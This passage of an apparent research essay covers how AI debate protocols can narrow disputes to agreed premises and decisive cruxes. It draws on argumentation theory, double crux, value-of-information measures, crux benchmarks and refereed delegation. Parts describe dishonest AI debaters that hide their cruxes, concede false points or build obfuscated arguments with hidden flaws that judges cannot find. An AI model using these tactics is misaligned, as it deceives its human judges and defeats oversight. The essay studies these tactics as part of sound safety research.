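Withdrawal is harder to regulate. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), distinguish an assertion, which its speaker must defend on request, from a concession, which only lets the opponent use a claim. They describe a permissive form of dialogue, in which participants may take back a commitment but may have to give up others that imply it, and a rigorous form, in which they can't take back concessions. Suppose the attacker accepts the premise about similar groups and then notices that it holds only for the full hundred. The attacker could withdraw the concession under permissive rules but not under rigorous ones. However, a debater who is losing the argument about the dropouts could use the same freedom to dispute the lottery again, and stipulation would no longer prevent evasion. A reasonable compromise would let debaters withdraw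 a concession if they tell the judge what fault they have found in the premise.

Walton and Krabbe also discuss "dark-side" commitments, which participants rely on without having stated them. For example, the tutoring analysis may assume that the two groups had equally good classroom teachers during the year. This assumption isn't among the ten premises, so neither debater can mark it as accepted or disputed. Questioning might reveal it if a debater has to explain why the tutoring alone would account for the gap in marks.

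A public record can also include acknowledgements that don't imply agreement. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) adapt Hamblin's approach to conversations in which an AI system explains a decision to a person. Both sides' moves go into public stores that work like a chat log. The person ends the conversation with the move "understand", which Vasileiou and colleagues chose over "agree" because someone can follow an explanation and still reject the decision.

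Debaters need a similar "no commitment" option when they sort premises. An attacker who has seen the marking scheme but never compared the recorded marks with the papers can't honestly call the seventh premise accepted or disputed. If the form offers only those two boxes, the attacker will probably tick "accepted" to save time. A third box would let the judge distinguish premises both sides have checked from those neither side wants to contest. It would also shorten the list of stipulations, perhaps by a lot.

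### Attack graphs and the issues inside them

A commitment store lists claims but doesn't show which ones must be accepted or rejected together. Researchers in abstract argumentation, a branch of AI that grew out of a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, draw a graph instead. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. Booth, Caminada and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Disagreement in Argument-based Reasoning*, describe a reasonable position on such a graph as a labelling of every argument as "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise.

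Five arguments cover the disputed part of the tutoring case:

- A: The tutored pupils averaged five points more than the others, so the programme raised test scores.
- B: The weakest tutored pupils left before the test, so the gap is misleading.
- C: The pupils who left were no weaker than those who stayed.
- D: The question is about skill in the subject, and the test only repeated the tutors' exercises.
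- E: The question is only about marks on that test.

Arguments B and C attack each other, as do D and E. B and D each attack A. The defender says that A, C and E are in and that B and D are out, while the attacker reverses every label. They therefore disagree about all five arguments, but the judge only needs to decide B and D to settle the rest. If B is out, C must be in, because C is B's only attacker. If D is also out, E must be in for the same reason, and A is in because both its attackers are out. If the judge accepts either B or D, A is out.

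The labels of B and D thus fix all the others. Booth and colleagues, following the logician Dov Gabbay, call such a set of arguments a critical set. C and E form another. Booth and colleagues define an issue as a group of arguments in which any two always have the same label or always have opposite labels. B and C form one issue, and D and E another. A is an issue by itself, because it can be out while C is in, if D succeeds. The graph therefore has three issues, but a judge who settles the first two also settles A.

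If the debaters now stipulate that the question is only about marks on that test, E is in, D is out, and B is the only threat left to A. A is then in whenever C is in and out whenever B is in, so A, B and C become a single issue, and the whole debate is about the dropouts. This is probably the best that stipulation can do, and the debaters achieved it by agreeing on a disputed point of definition. Agreeing that a lottery picked the pupils would not have changed the graph, because nobody was attacking that premise.

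Counting disputed claims can therefore exaggerate a disagreement. Booth and colleagues give an example with eight arguments in three separate clusters, one with four arguments and two with two each. People who differ on all four arguments in the large cluster disagree on one issue, while people who differ on all four arguments in the small clusters disagree on two.

The method also has a major limitation, which is that its critical sets cover only the objections that somebody has already raised. Under the labelling rules, an argument that nobody attacks is always in. Suppose head teachers rigged the lottery. If someone added this as a sixth argument, attacking A, and nobody could answer it, A would be out whatever the judge thought of the dropouts or the test. If nobody raised it, the graph would look complete but point to the wrong dispute.

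Drawing the graph also takes skill. In *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017) observe that people often need considerable training to use such diagrams. Their example is a 2012 BBC radio discussion about debt. Claire Fox worried that writing off debts would remove the discipline that savers need. Nick Dearden, a debt relief campaigner, partly agreed and mentioned that South Korea had rewarded saving as its economy grew. He then pointed out that massive debts had already been written off, though not for the people most in need.

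Nothing in the graph attacks the South Korean argument, so it is common ground. The argument that savers need discipline and the argument from past write-offs attack each other, and Cerutti and colleagues call these two an issue. By their own definition, the issue also includes Fox's conclusion that writing off debt would be unhelpful, because that conclusion is in whenever the argument for discipline is in and out whenever that argument is out. If specialists can omit an argument from an issue in a graph of four arguments, a judge shouldn't accept a debater's sorting of a larger dispute without checking it. For graphs like this one, at least, a computer can do the checking once the arrows are drawn.

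Three labels are also a poor fit for disputes about probability. In a podcast conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differed mainly over the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Under the three labels, Erdil might count as rejecting the claim and Kokotajlo as accepting it. But both thought the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a workable plan either way. Patel had expected a debate but found more agreement.

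### Agreeing on the parts and on the whole

All these tools take claims one at a time or in small groups, but people can disagree about every part of a package and still accept the whole. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, build graphs in which arguments can support as well as attack one another, and merge the graphs of people in conflict to find agreements that both could accept. In their example, a hypothetical Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel officially and opposes a stop to settlement building, while a hypothetical Palestinian holds the opposite view on both points. Yet each ranks an agreement that includes both recognition and a stop to settlement building second out of four, above one that changes nothing.

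That is a compromise between wishes, and debaters can't trade one fact for another. But they can have the reverse problem, where they accept each premise while doubting that all of them are true. Suppose each of the eight accepted premises in the tutoring case independently has a 95% chance of being true. Accepting any one of them is reasonable, but the chance that all eight are true is only about 66%. A debater could sincerely accept every premise and still doubt the analysis, and a procedure that records only the eight acceptances would miss that doubt. The debaters should therefore also say how confident they are that all eight are true.

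### Disputes about a word

Sorting claims into agreed and disputed fails when the two sides only seem to disagree. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes a test for such cases. The two sides stop using the contested word and try to state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was about more than the word; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

In the tutoring case, the debaters should bar the word "raised", as in "the programme raised test scores". They can agree that the eighty pupils who stayed averaged five points more than the comparison group, but they still disagree about whether the full hundred would have done better than that group if everyone had sat the test. Their dispute about dropouts is therefore real. Their dispute about the test may not be, because if "test scores" is barred, both might say that the tutors' exercises helped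 pupils with that particular paper, and that nobody knows whether they would do better on unfamiliar questions. In that case they have no factual disagreement left about the test, and need only a ruling on which of those two questions the judge is supposed to decide.

Chalmers acknowledges a limit to the test. Some words, perhaps including "ought", may be so basic that no other vocabulary can express the same disagreement, so two people who can't restate their dispute without such a word may still really disagree. This is unlikely to matter in a debate about attendance and marks, but it could matter in one about whether the school ought to buy the programme.

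Debaters should apply the ban to accepted premises too, although Chalmers designed it for disputes. If they each restate the premise about similar groups without the phrase "the tutored pupils" and make different claims, they never agreed on that premise. The check adds only a sentence or two per premise.

### Too little in common

The sides may also disagree so thoroughly that nothing they share can settle the matter. Robert Fogelin called this deep disagreement in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). On his account, argument works only when people share a background of beliefs and ways of resolving differences. How heated a quarrel is doesn't determine whether it is deep, and even people who are calm, well informed and free of bias can disagree deeply. In the abortion debate, one of Fogelin's examples, the sides may accept the same biological facts but disagree about the moral standing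 of the fetus. Fogelin concluded that people in such disputes can still persuade each other, but argument can't rationally resolve the disagreement.

An attacker might accept the first eight of the ten premises about the tutoring programme but hold that no written test measures learning. All the defender's evidence consists of marks on written tests, and none of the eight agreed premises bears on whether those marks measure learning. The length of the agreed list is therefore a poor guide to whether the debaters share enough to argue from.

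*Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) shows how agents can agree completely about the arguments and still reach different conclusions. In one example, three agents start with the same four arguments and the same attacks between them, but rank the values behind the arguments differently. An attack fails for an agent who prefers the value behind the argument under attack, so the agents end up accepting three different sets of arguments. In a debate over whether to buy the tutoring programme, one debater might care most about raising average marks and another about keeping weak pupils in the class. They could stipulate every fact in the case and still give opposite answers. The judge would then see from an honest record that a choice between values remains.

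Richard Feldman replied to Fogelin in 2005 that people in a deep disagreement can respond rationally by suspending judgement. He argued that if neither side can give the other a good reason, each should become less sure, and that recognising this resolves the dispute even though nobody has won. The reply is convincing but limited. A judge can follow the advice if the rules allow an undecided verdict, but it is less useful to someone who must decide this week whether to rely on the analysis.

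Two copies of one language model will probably rarely disagree this deeply. The judge is more likely to disagree with both of them. For example, a head teacher who distrusts written tests might have to judge between two debaters who both assume such tests are reliable.

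## Choosing the disputed premise that matters most

Once two debaters have set aside what they agree on, they may still dispute several premises, most of which may make little difference to the answer. The tutoring analysis leaves two, but an analysis with a hundred premises could leave twenty. Debaters who took those in order might use up their words on whether the average pupil attended 85% or 90% of the sessions before reaching the dropouts. The proposed procedure lets them argue only about the premise that matters most, but it includes no method for finding it.

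### Looking for a double crux

Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, set out a way for two people to find it together. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, had developed the method for its classes. Suppose one person believes a claim, A, and the other rejects it. They look for a second claim, B, that meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B as well, and the person who believes A also believes B.
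- The believer would give up A on learning that B was false.
- The other person would accept A on learning that B was true.

In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms. B is the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. If B meets all three conditions, whether each person accepts A depends on whether they accept B. They can then stop arguing about uniforms and find out how students treat each other. Ideally B is more concrete than A. If B is still too vague to check, they look for a claim C that B depends on, and then a D, until they reach something they can research or test.

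In double crux, the pair begin by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. Each writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. Then each imagines learning the answer to a crux and asks whether it would change their mind. This check helps because people often argue about points that matter to neither of them. CFAR describes someone fidgeting for ten minutes while another person proves a side point that could never have changed the listener's mind. With double crux, the listener can say at the start that the point wouldn't change their mind.

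This takes candour, and AI debaters have little reason to offer it. CFAR's prerequisites include humility, good faith and curiosity. According to its essay, people in an ordinary argument have an incentive to hide how their beliefs fit together, so that attacks will miss. A debater rewarded for winning has the same incentive. If the defender of the tutoring analysis admits that it would fail if the weakest pupils had left, the attacker knows which premise to attack. A dishonest defender would rather name attendance as the crux and win on that. Debaters who argue for an assigned side may have no belief to change, so the useful question for them is what would change the judge's mind.

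Even willing people find it hard to identify their own cruxes. CFAR's essay calls this the weakest part of its teaching. Sabien's later version for CFAR's handbook, *Double Crux*, still labels the account preliminary and mentions a separate class on finding cruxes, which students take first.

### Beliefs with no single crux

Some disagreements may also have no crux. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objected that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. A view on whether to raise taxes, for instance, usually rests on many considerations, and changing one's mind about one of them would often leave the overall view the same. Lewis added that a claim can be a crux for one person and not the other, and that two people may agree on which side a consideration supports but not on how strongly. He thought the benefits people reported came mainly from the collaborative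 attitude the method requires.

*Death by a Single Cut* gives the example of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has several independent proofs. A mathematician who found a flaw in one proof would still believe the theorem. Only something as drastic as the failure of mathematics in general would change their mind. A well-supported belief may therefore have no useful crux, and a debater who can't name one isn't necessarily being stubborn.

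A premise is a strict crux if the conclusion can't be true without it. Debaters can test for this by writing down how confident they are in each, since nobody should be more confident of a conclusion than of a premise it requires. Suppose the defender is 80% sure that the programme raised scores but only 60% sure that the pupils who left resembled the rest. The defender must then think it at least as likely as not that scores rose even if the leavers were weaker, perhaps because the gain looks too large for the dropouts to explain. The premise about the leavers still matters to this defender, but it isn't a strict crux.

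CFAR's essay addresses part of the objection. Two people who can't find a single crux may each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and the essay advises them to say so and continue however seems best. People who teach the method have also replied that a dispute often depends on one background assumption that neither side has noticed. For example, many textbooks and experiments support the usual figure for the acceleration of falling objects, but anyone who discovered they were standing on the Moon would discard all of that evidence at once. The seventh premise of the tutoring analysis is an assumption of this kind, because every comparison of averages is worthless if the recorded marks are wrong.

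Another reply is that being a crux is a matter of degree. If so, much of what Lewis said is right, since a premise that would move someone from 70% to 60% is just one consideration among others. But the reply also suggests that debaters would do better to ask how much they would learn by settling each premise, which is a question with a numerical answer.

### Value of information

The value of information is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to reduce uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. For a claim with probability x, the entropy is

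H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This is 1 bit when the probability is 50%, 0.469 bits when it is 90% or 10%, and zero when the claim is certainly true or certainly false. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the value of information as the present entropy minus the entropy expected after the answer is known:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

The judge of a debate currently assigns probability p to the conclusion and q to the premise. The probability of the conclusion becomes p₁ if the premise turns out to be true and p₀ if it turns out false.

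Suppose the judge is 50% sure of a premise, and would give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 if the premise were true and 0.1 if it were false. The judge's current probability for the conclusion is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the entropy about the conclusion is 1 bit. Settling the premise either way would reduce the entropy to 0.469 bits, so the judge would gain 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information.

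With the same numbers, the debaters disagree about the conclusion only because they disagree about the premise. Both give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 if the premise is true and 0.1 if it is false. A debater who gives the premise a probability of 0.9 therefore gives the conclusion 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while a debater who gives the premise 0.1 gives the conclusion 0.18. They differ by 0.64, but they would agree once they learned whether the premise is true, because both would move to 0.9 or both to 0.1.

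The table compares this premise with two others. In every row, the judge initially gives the premise a 50% probability of being true, and the debaters give it 90% and 10%.

| Conclusion if the premise is true | Conclusion if it is false | Judge's gain | Debaters' gap before | Debaters' gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.189 bits | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

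How sharply debaters disagree about a premise is a poor guide to its importance. The bottom row, for example, might describe a dispute over whether tutoring took place in the morning or the afternoon. The debaters disagree about this as sharply as they do about the other two premises, but the answer would not change either debater's conclusion or the judge's.

In the tutoring case, suppose the analysis is right if and only if the dropout premise and the test premise both hold. The judge gives the dropout premise a 50% probability and the test premise 90%, and treats them as independent, so the analysis has a 45% chance of being right. Settling the dropout premise is expected to remove 0.758 bits of uncertainty about the analysis, while settling the test premise is expected to remove 0.093, about an eighth as much. The judge should recalculate these values after each ruling, because they change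 during the debate. If the defender loses on the dropout premise, the analysis fails and the test premise no longer matters. If the defender wins, the probability that the analysis is right rises to 90%, and settling the test premise would remove the remaining 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The initial ranking would then undervalue the test premise.

The formula also quantifies Lewis's objection. Suppose CFAR's eight co-cruxes are each independently 50% likely to be true, and the conclusion holds exactly when at least five of them are. The judge then begins with 0.945 bits of uncertainty, and settling any one premise removes about 0.06 bits on average. A debate about a single premise would achieve very little, however well the debaters chose the premise. They would do better to discuss each premise briefly, or to argue about how the eight combine to support the conclusion.

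### The judge's uncertainty and the debaters' disagreement

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two versions of this measure. The first divides the value of information by its maximum, the entropy of the original question. So the premise worth 0.531 bits out of 1 resolves 53% of the judge's uncertainty, and each of the eight co-cruxes about 6%. The second, the "value of discrimination", is how much settling a question is expected to shrink the disagreement between two people. It can be negative, since people may read the same answer in opposite ways and end up further apart.

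The two measures can give very different results. Settling the premise worth 0.531 bits removes all of the disagreement between the debaters but only about half of the judge's uncertainty. Conversely, a judge who suspects that head teachers rigged the lottery would learn a great deal from settling that question, but a search for the crux between the debaters would miss it because they don't disagree about it. Since debate exists to inform the judge, what the debaters discuss should depend on the judge's probabilities.

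The debaters' own probabilities would also understate the value of settling a premise. A debater who is already 90% sure of the premise in the first row expects to gain only 0.211 bits from having it settled, compared with 0.531 for the undecided judge. However, a weak judge may not know enough to give good probabilities. A judge who has never heard that dropouts can distort an average would give the conclusion the same probability whether or not the weakest pupils had left, and so would calculate that settling this premise has zero value. The debaters may have to explain why a premise matters before asking the judge how much it matters.

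The calculation also assumes that the judge will learn the answer for certain, but a debate can't guarantee this. If the debate over the premise in the first row reached the right answer only 80% of the time, its value would fall from 0.531 bits to 0.173. If a document could settle the less important premise in the second row beyond doubt, the judge would gain slightly more from that premise, 0.189 bits. This supports CFAR's preference for concrete claims. In the tutoring case, it favours arguing about the leavers' earlier marks, which the school may have on file, over arguing about how they would have done had they stayed.

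McCaslin and colleagues tested whether careful interviews produce more informative forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 precise questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites.

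The comparison makes the interviews look somewhat better than they should, because nobody chose the popular questions for what they would reveal about extinction. It also relies on only eight raters. Even the best interview question resolved only 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the fifth best resolved 1.37%. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between two opposed groups. Lewis's description seems about right for a question this broad. A single analysis with ten premises is a more promising place to look for a crux.

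### How well language models propose cruxes

Language models acting as debaters or as a third party can choose the decisive premise only if they can recognise one. Dai and colleagues tested a similar ability. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and gave eight language models up to ten news articles on each. For each question, the model had to propose one yes-or-no question, or crux, that would resolve within a set period of up to 30 days and help answer the original question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then searched the news for how and when the crux had resolved. Dai and colleagues compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average in the 24 hours after.

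Dai and colleagues could observe only one of a crux's two possible answers, so they couldn't calculate the value of information for any single crux. Instead, they scored each price movement by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a probability has moved. The average score over many cruxes is an unbiased estimate of the value of information, provided that market prices are right on average. This method also counts news as informative when it makes people less sure. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, entropy, which measures uncertainty, rises by 0.531 bits, but the divergence is 0.737 bits.

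Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. A crux that resolved at a random moment would have scored 0.007, because prices always move a little. Only these three models beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for comparing eight models. Picking the largest price movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129, which no forecaster could expect to match.

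Scores rose with general ability, correlating at 0.90 with an index of more than 50 other benchmarks, though this comes from only eight models. Current models may well do better, since Dai and colleagues couldn't test the latest ones without the risk that their training data included the outcomes. Cruxes from the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, also helped other models forecast. Telling those models how the cruxes had resolved reduced their average squared forecasting error from 0.198 to 0.176.

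A crux's score depended heavily on its exact wording. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two people, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Similarly, a debater who demanded proof that the leavers had been "failing", when "weaker than average" would be enough, could turn a useful premise into one that gives the judge almost no information.

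CruxBench is in some respects a harder test than a debate would be. The models had to foresee both an event and its timing, and 64.2% of their cruxes resolved to "no" because nothing happened before the deadline. Unrelated news could also move the price. Debaters who choose among ten written premises face neither problem, so the low scores don't show that models would choose badly in the tutoring case. They do show that a model can write a sensible, well-formed question that turns out to be uninformative. Even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the eight models, 93.9% of the questions could be resolved.

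### Cruxes named before the argument

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict what its own arguments will depend on. The paper defines a crux as a subquestion on which a model's separate answers to the same request disagree, and which might have changed the conclusion. If every answer assumes that an airline has enough cash, the airline's cash position isn't a crux in this sense, however important it may be.

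Reber and colleagues used two sets of forecasts. One covered 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts of each game, all based on the same scouting reports. The other covered 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with about 30 forecasts of each event. They asked a model to predict the cruxes before it saw any forecast. Then they had a model compare the finished forecasts two at a time and extract the factual questions on which each pair disagreed.

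To measure the match, they drew 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes for each game or event and grouped those with the same meaning. The overlap, which is the share of groups containing both kinds, averaged 13.4% for the basketball games and 39.9% for the Metaculus events.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce, because a group with only one crux can never contain both kinds and a large group almost always will. Reber and colleagues therefore kept the groups as they were, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the 50 cruxes, and measured the overlap again, repeating this 1,000 times. After a shuffle, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both kinds and a group of five has a 95% chance. The Metaculus and basketball baselines differ because the Metaculus cruxes fell into about five large groups per event and the basketball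 cruxes into about twenty smaller ones.

| Forecasts | Overlap | Shuffled baseline | Below their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 games |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 events |

The overlap between predicted and discovered cruxes was far below the baseline, which is roughly what it would have been if the predicted cruxes had been a random sample of the discovered ones. The model was therefore predicting a different kind of dispute from those that arose. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, for example, it suggested that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed on facts such as how many times Iowa State had won the ball from an opponent in an earlier game. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model predicted a dispute over cash, but the forecasts differed in how much weight they gave to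 the recent bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines.

Part of the mismatch came from vague cruxes. When Reber and colleagues asked for cruxes as specific as the discovered ones, the gap below the baseline in the basketball games narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but this was because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap also appeared with three other model families, though its size varied.

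The study has several limits, most of which Reber and colleagues acknowledge. The most serious for a debate is that it counts every crux equally. The model may have predicted the important disagreements and missed only trivial ones, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with each crux weighted by its value of information. The predicting models were mostly small, and for the Metaculus events the predictor was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. The program that decided whether two cruxes matched had been checked against another language model, not against people. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Forecasts also differ from debates because no forecaster was answering an opponent.

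Even with those limits, the result counts against asking debaters to list cruxes before they have argued. In the tutoring case, a list written in advance might contain "Was the test fair?" and "Did dropouts matter?". The useful question is what marks the twenty leavers had earned before they left, but this becomes clear only after the defender writes that they had moved house and the attacker replies that they had been failing. The Louvre example in CruxBench suggests that this difference in wording could decide whether the judge learns anything.

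Debaters may not need to argue for long before choosing a crux. Reber and colleagues also extracted cruxes from a single finished forecast. In the basketball games, these fell only 6.4 points below the baseline, compared with 26.8 for cruxes predicted in advance, and for the Metaculus events they roughly matched it. Some of this improvement may come from the instructions, which were nearly the same as those for a pair of forecasts. A single forecast also missed many of the cruxes that appeared across all nine. But having each side write one argument first would take little time and should give a much better list of cruxes than starting with no arguments. Jiang and colleagues tested a protocol that goes further by picking a new crux at every turn from what the two models have just written.

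Timing matters for stipulations too, because an accepted premise may turn out to be the crux. The premise about similar scores looked safe to accept until the debaters argued about the dropouts and found it ambiguous. Debaters can safely fix the wording of the question at the start, but they should exchange opening arguments before any agreement on the premises becomes binding.

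## What complexity theory proves about narrowing a debate to one claim

Neither people nor language models can easily predict which premise will decide a dispute. But when two computers get different results from the same calculation, a simple search finds the exact step where they diverged. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and communication a problem needs, has theorems on when a judge can settle a large dispute by checking one small piece of it. The conditions of these theorems matter for stipulation because a judge who checks one piece accepts the rest without checking it.

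### Two machines and a referee

Suppose a client with a slow computer pays two companies to run the same program of 1,024 steps, and the companies report different results. The client could rerun the program, but paid the companies to avoid doing that. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposed a method that requires less computation from the client, called refereed delegation. The client acts as referee and asks what each machine's memory contained after step 512. If the contents match, the machines diverged in the second half of the program; otherwise, they diverged in the first half. The client then asks about the middle of that half, and continues in the same way. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow 1,024 steps to one, and twenty would be enough for a million steps. The machines agree on the memory before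 the remaining step but not after it, so the client can run that step to see which machine got it wrong.

In practice the companies send hashes, which are short fingerprints of the memory. A company that has sent one can't later pretend the memory was different.

Whenever the two machines' reports match at some point in the program's run, the referee treats everything before that point as settled and never checks it. This form of stipulation is safe if at least one machine ran the program correctly. That machine's reports are all true, so any report that both machines make is true. The referee doesn't need to know in advance which machine to trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the later journal article, gives the same guarantee for several servers when only one is honest, and describes a working prototype for Windows programs.

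The guarantee fails if both machines are wrong. Suppose both make the same mistake at step 100, and one of them makes another at step 700. Their memories match after step 512, so the referee never looks at step 100. The search ends at step 700, the referee rejects the machine that made two mistakes, and the client accepts the other machine's wrong result. If both had made only the mistake at step 100, they would have reported the same result, and there would have been no dispute.

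*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method to neural network training, where the search ends at a single mathematical operation. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model would take. *Verde* also deals with disagreements between honest machines, which arise because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This is rather like a verbal dispute between people, and the remedy is similar, because everyone has to settle the order of operations before starting.

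Assuming that one party is honest is more reasonable in some settings than in others. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the assumption back to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues, and reports that one of the refereed protocols is used commercially to make competing agents truthful. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) rejects the assumption as too strong for a network whose members act only in their own interest, because such a network may have no honest member. AI debaters rewarded only for winning are closer to the members of that network.

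### The same guarantee for premises

The matching result for stipulation is that if one debater is honest and knows whether each premise is true, every premise that both debaters accept is true. This follows because the honest debater accepts only true premises.

A dishonest debater therefore can't get a false premise onto the list. It can still keep true premises off by disputing them, which takes up the judge's time but doesn't make the list less reliable.

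Real debaters may lack either the honesty or the knowledge this condition requires, but knowledge is harder to secure. Honesty can fail when debaters concede false points for tactical reasons, as they could under OpenAI's concede-or-challenge rules, and better incentives might prevent that. But even an honest debater won't know whether every premise is true. A machine can check each step of a program by running it, whereas a debater who reads the tutoring analysis can't rerun the lottery or watch the markers at work.

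When debaters have imperfect knowledge, requiring both to accept a premise protects the judge less than it appears to. Suppose the honest debater overlooks a false premise 10% of the time. A dishonest opponent who wants that premise stipulated will always accept it, so it is stipulated 10% of the time, just as if only the honest debater had to accept it. Two honest debaters whose mistakes were independent would both accept it only 1% of the time, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

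### When nobody can say which step is wrong

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can, in principle, settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that would take a judge astronomically long to solve alone. Their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always knows which step to dispute. Real debaters don't have that power, and Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could exploit this with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find even if both know it exists.

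Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Alice falsely claims that it is prime. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has smaller factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has to choose a half to dispute. If he knew the right one every time, about 1,024 halvings would lead him to the smaller factor, just as the referee's ten questions lead to a faulty step. But he would then have factored the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible. If Bob guesses, his chance of being right every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

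Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that his test is much easier to check than Alice's ranges. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument may contain several substantial falsehoods, none of them obvious.

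Length and complexity don't distinguish such arguments from honest ones, which can also be long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half finished.

Removing agreed premises does little to help. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 premises, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false but has no idea which. Each premise is then 99.9% likely to be true. A debater who accepts every premise that is more than 99% likely to be true will accept all 1,000 and lose. A debater who disputes every premise has removed nothing, and one who disputes a single premise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Looking for the most informative premise doesn't help either, because if a judge thinks the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none, settling any one premise would remove only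 about 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about whether it is flawed.

Agreement helps with premises the debaters can check. If they could verify 900 of the 1,000, the chance of picking the false premise would rise to 1 in 100. But the dishonest debater wrote the argument and would do best to rest it on premises nobody can check.

This is consistent with the guarantee about stipulated premises, because the honest debater here knows that the conclusion is false but not which premise is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose any flaw in it. That could be true because the argument is small, or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Later work on debate has returned to this idea.

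### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the entire argument in steps that a careful person could check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less. When each step has a definite answer, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

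One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a written plan that includes leaving out any study with a clear flaw. When she leaves one out, she states the probability that a human rater would agree it has a clear flaw, perhaps 75%. If Bob objects, human raters check that study for a clear flaw, and they judge no other step. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

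Every step Bob doesn't object to becomes a stipulation. This is much safer than letting debaters agree on a list of headings, because Bob can examine each step in full before deciding whether to object.

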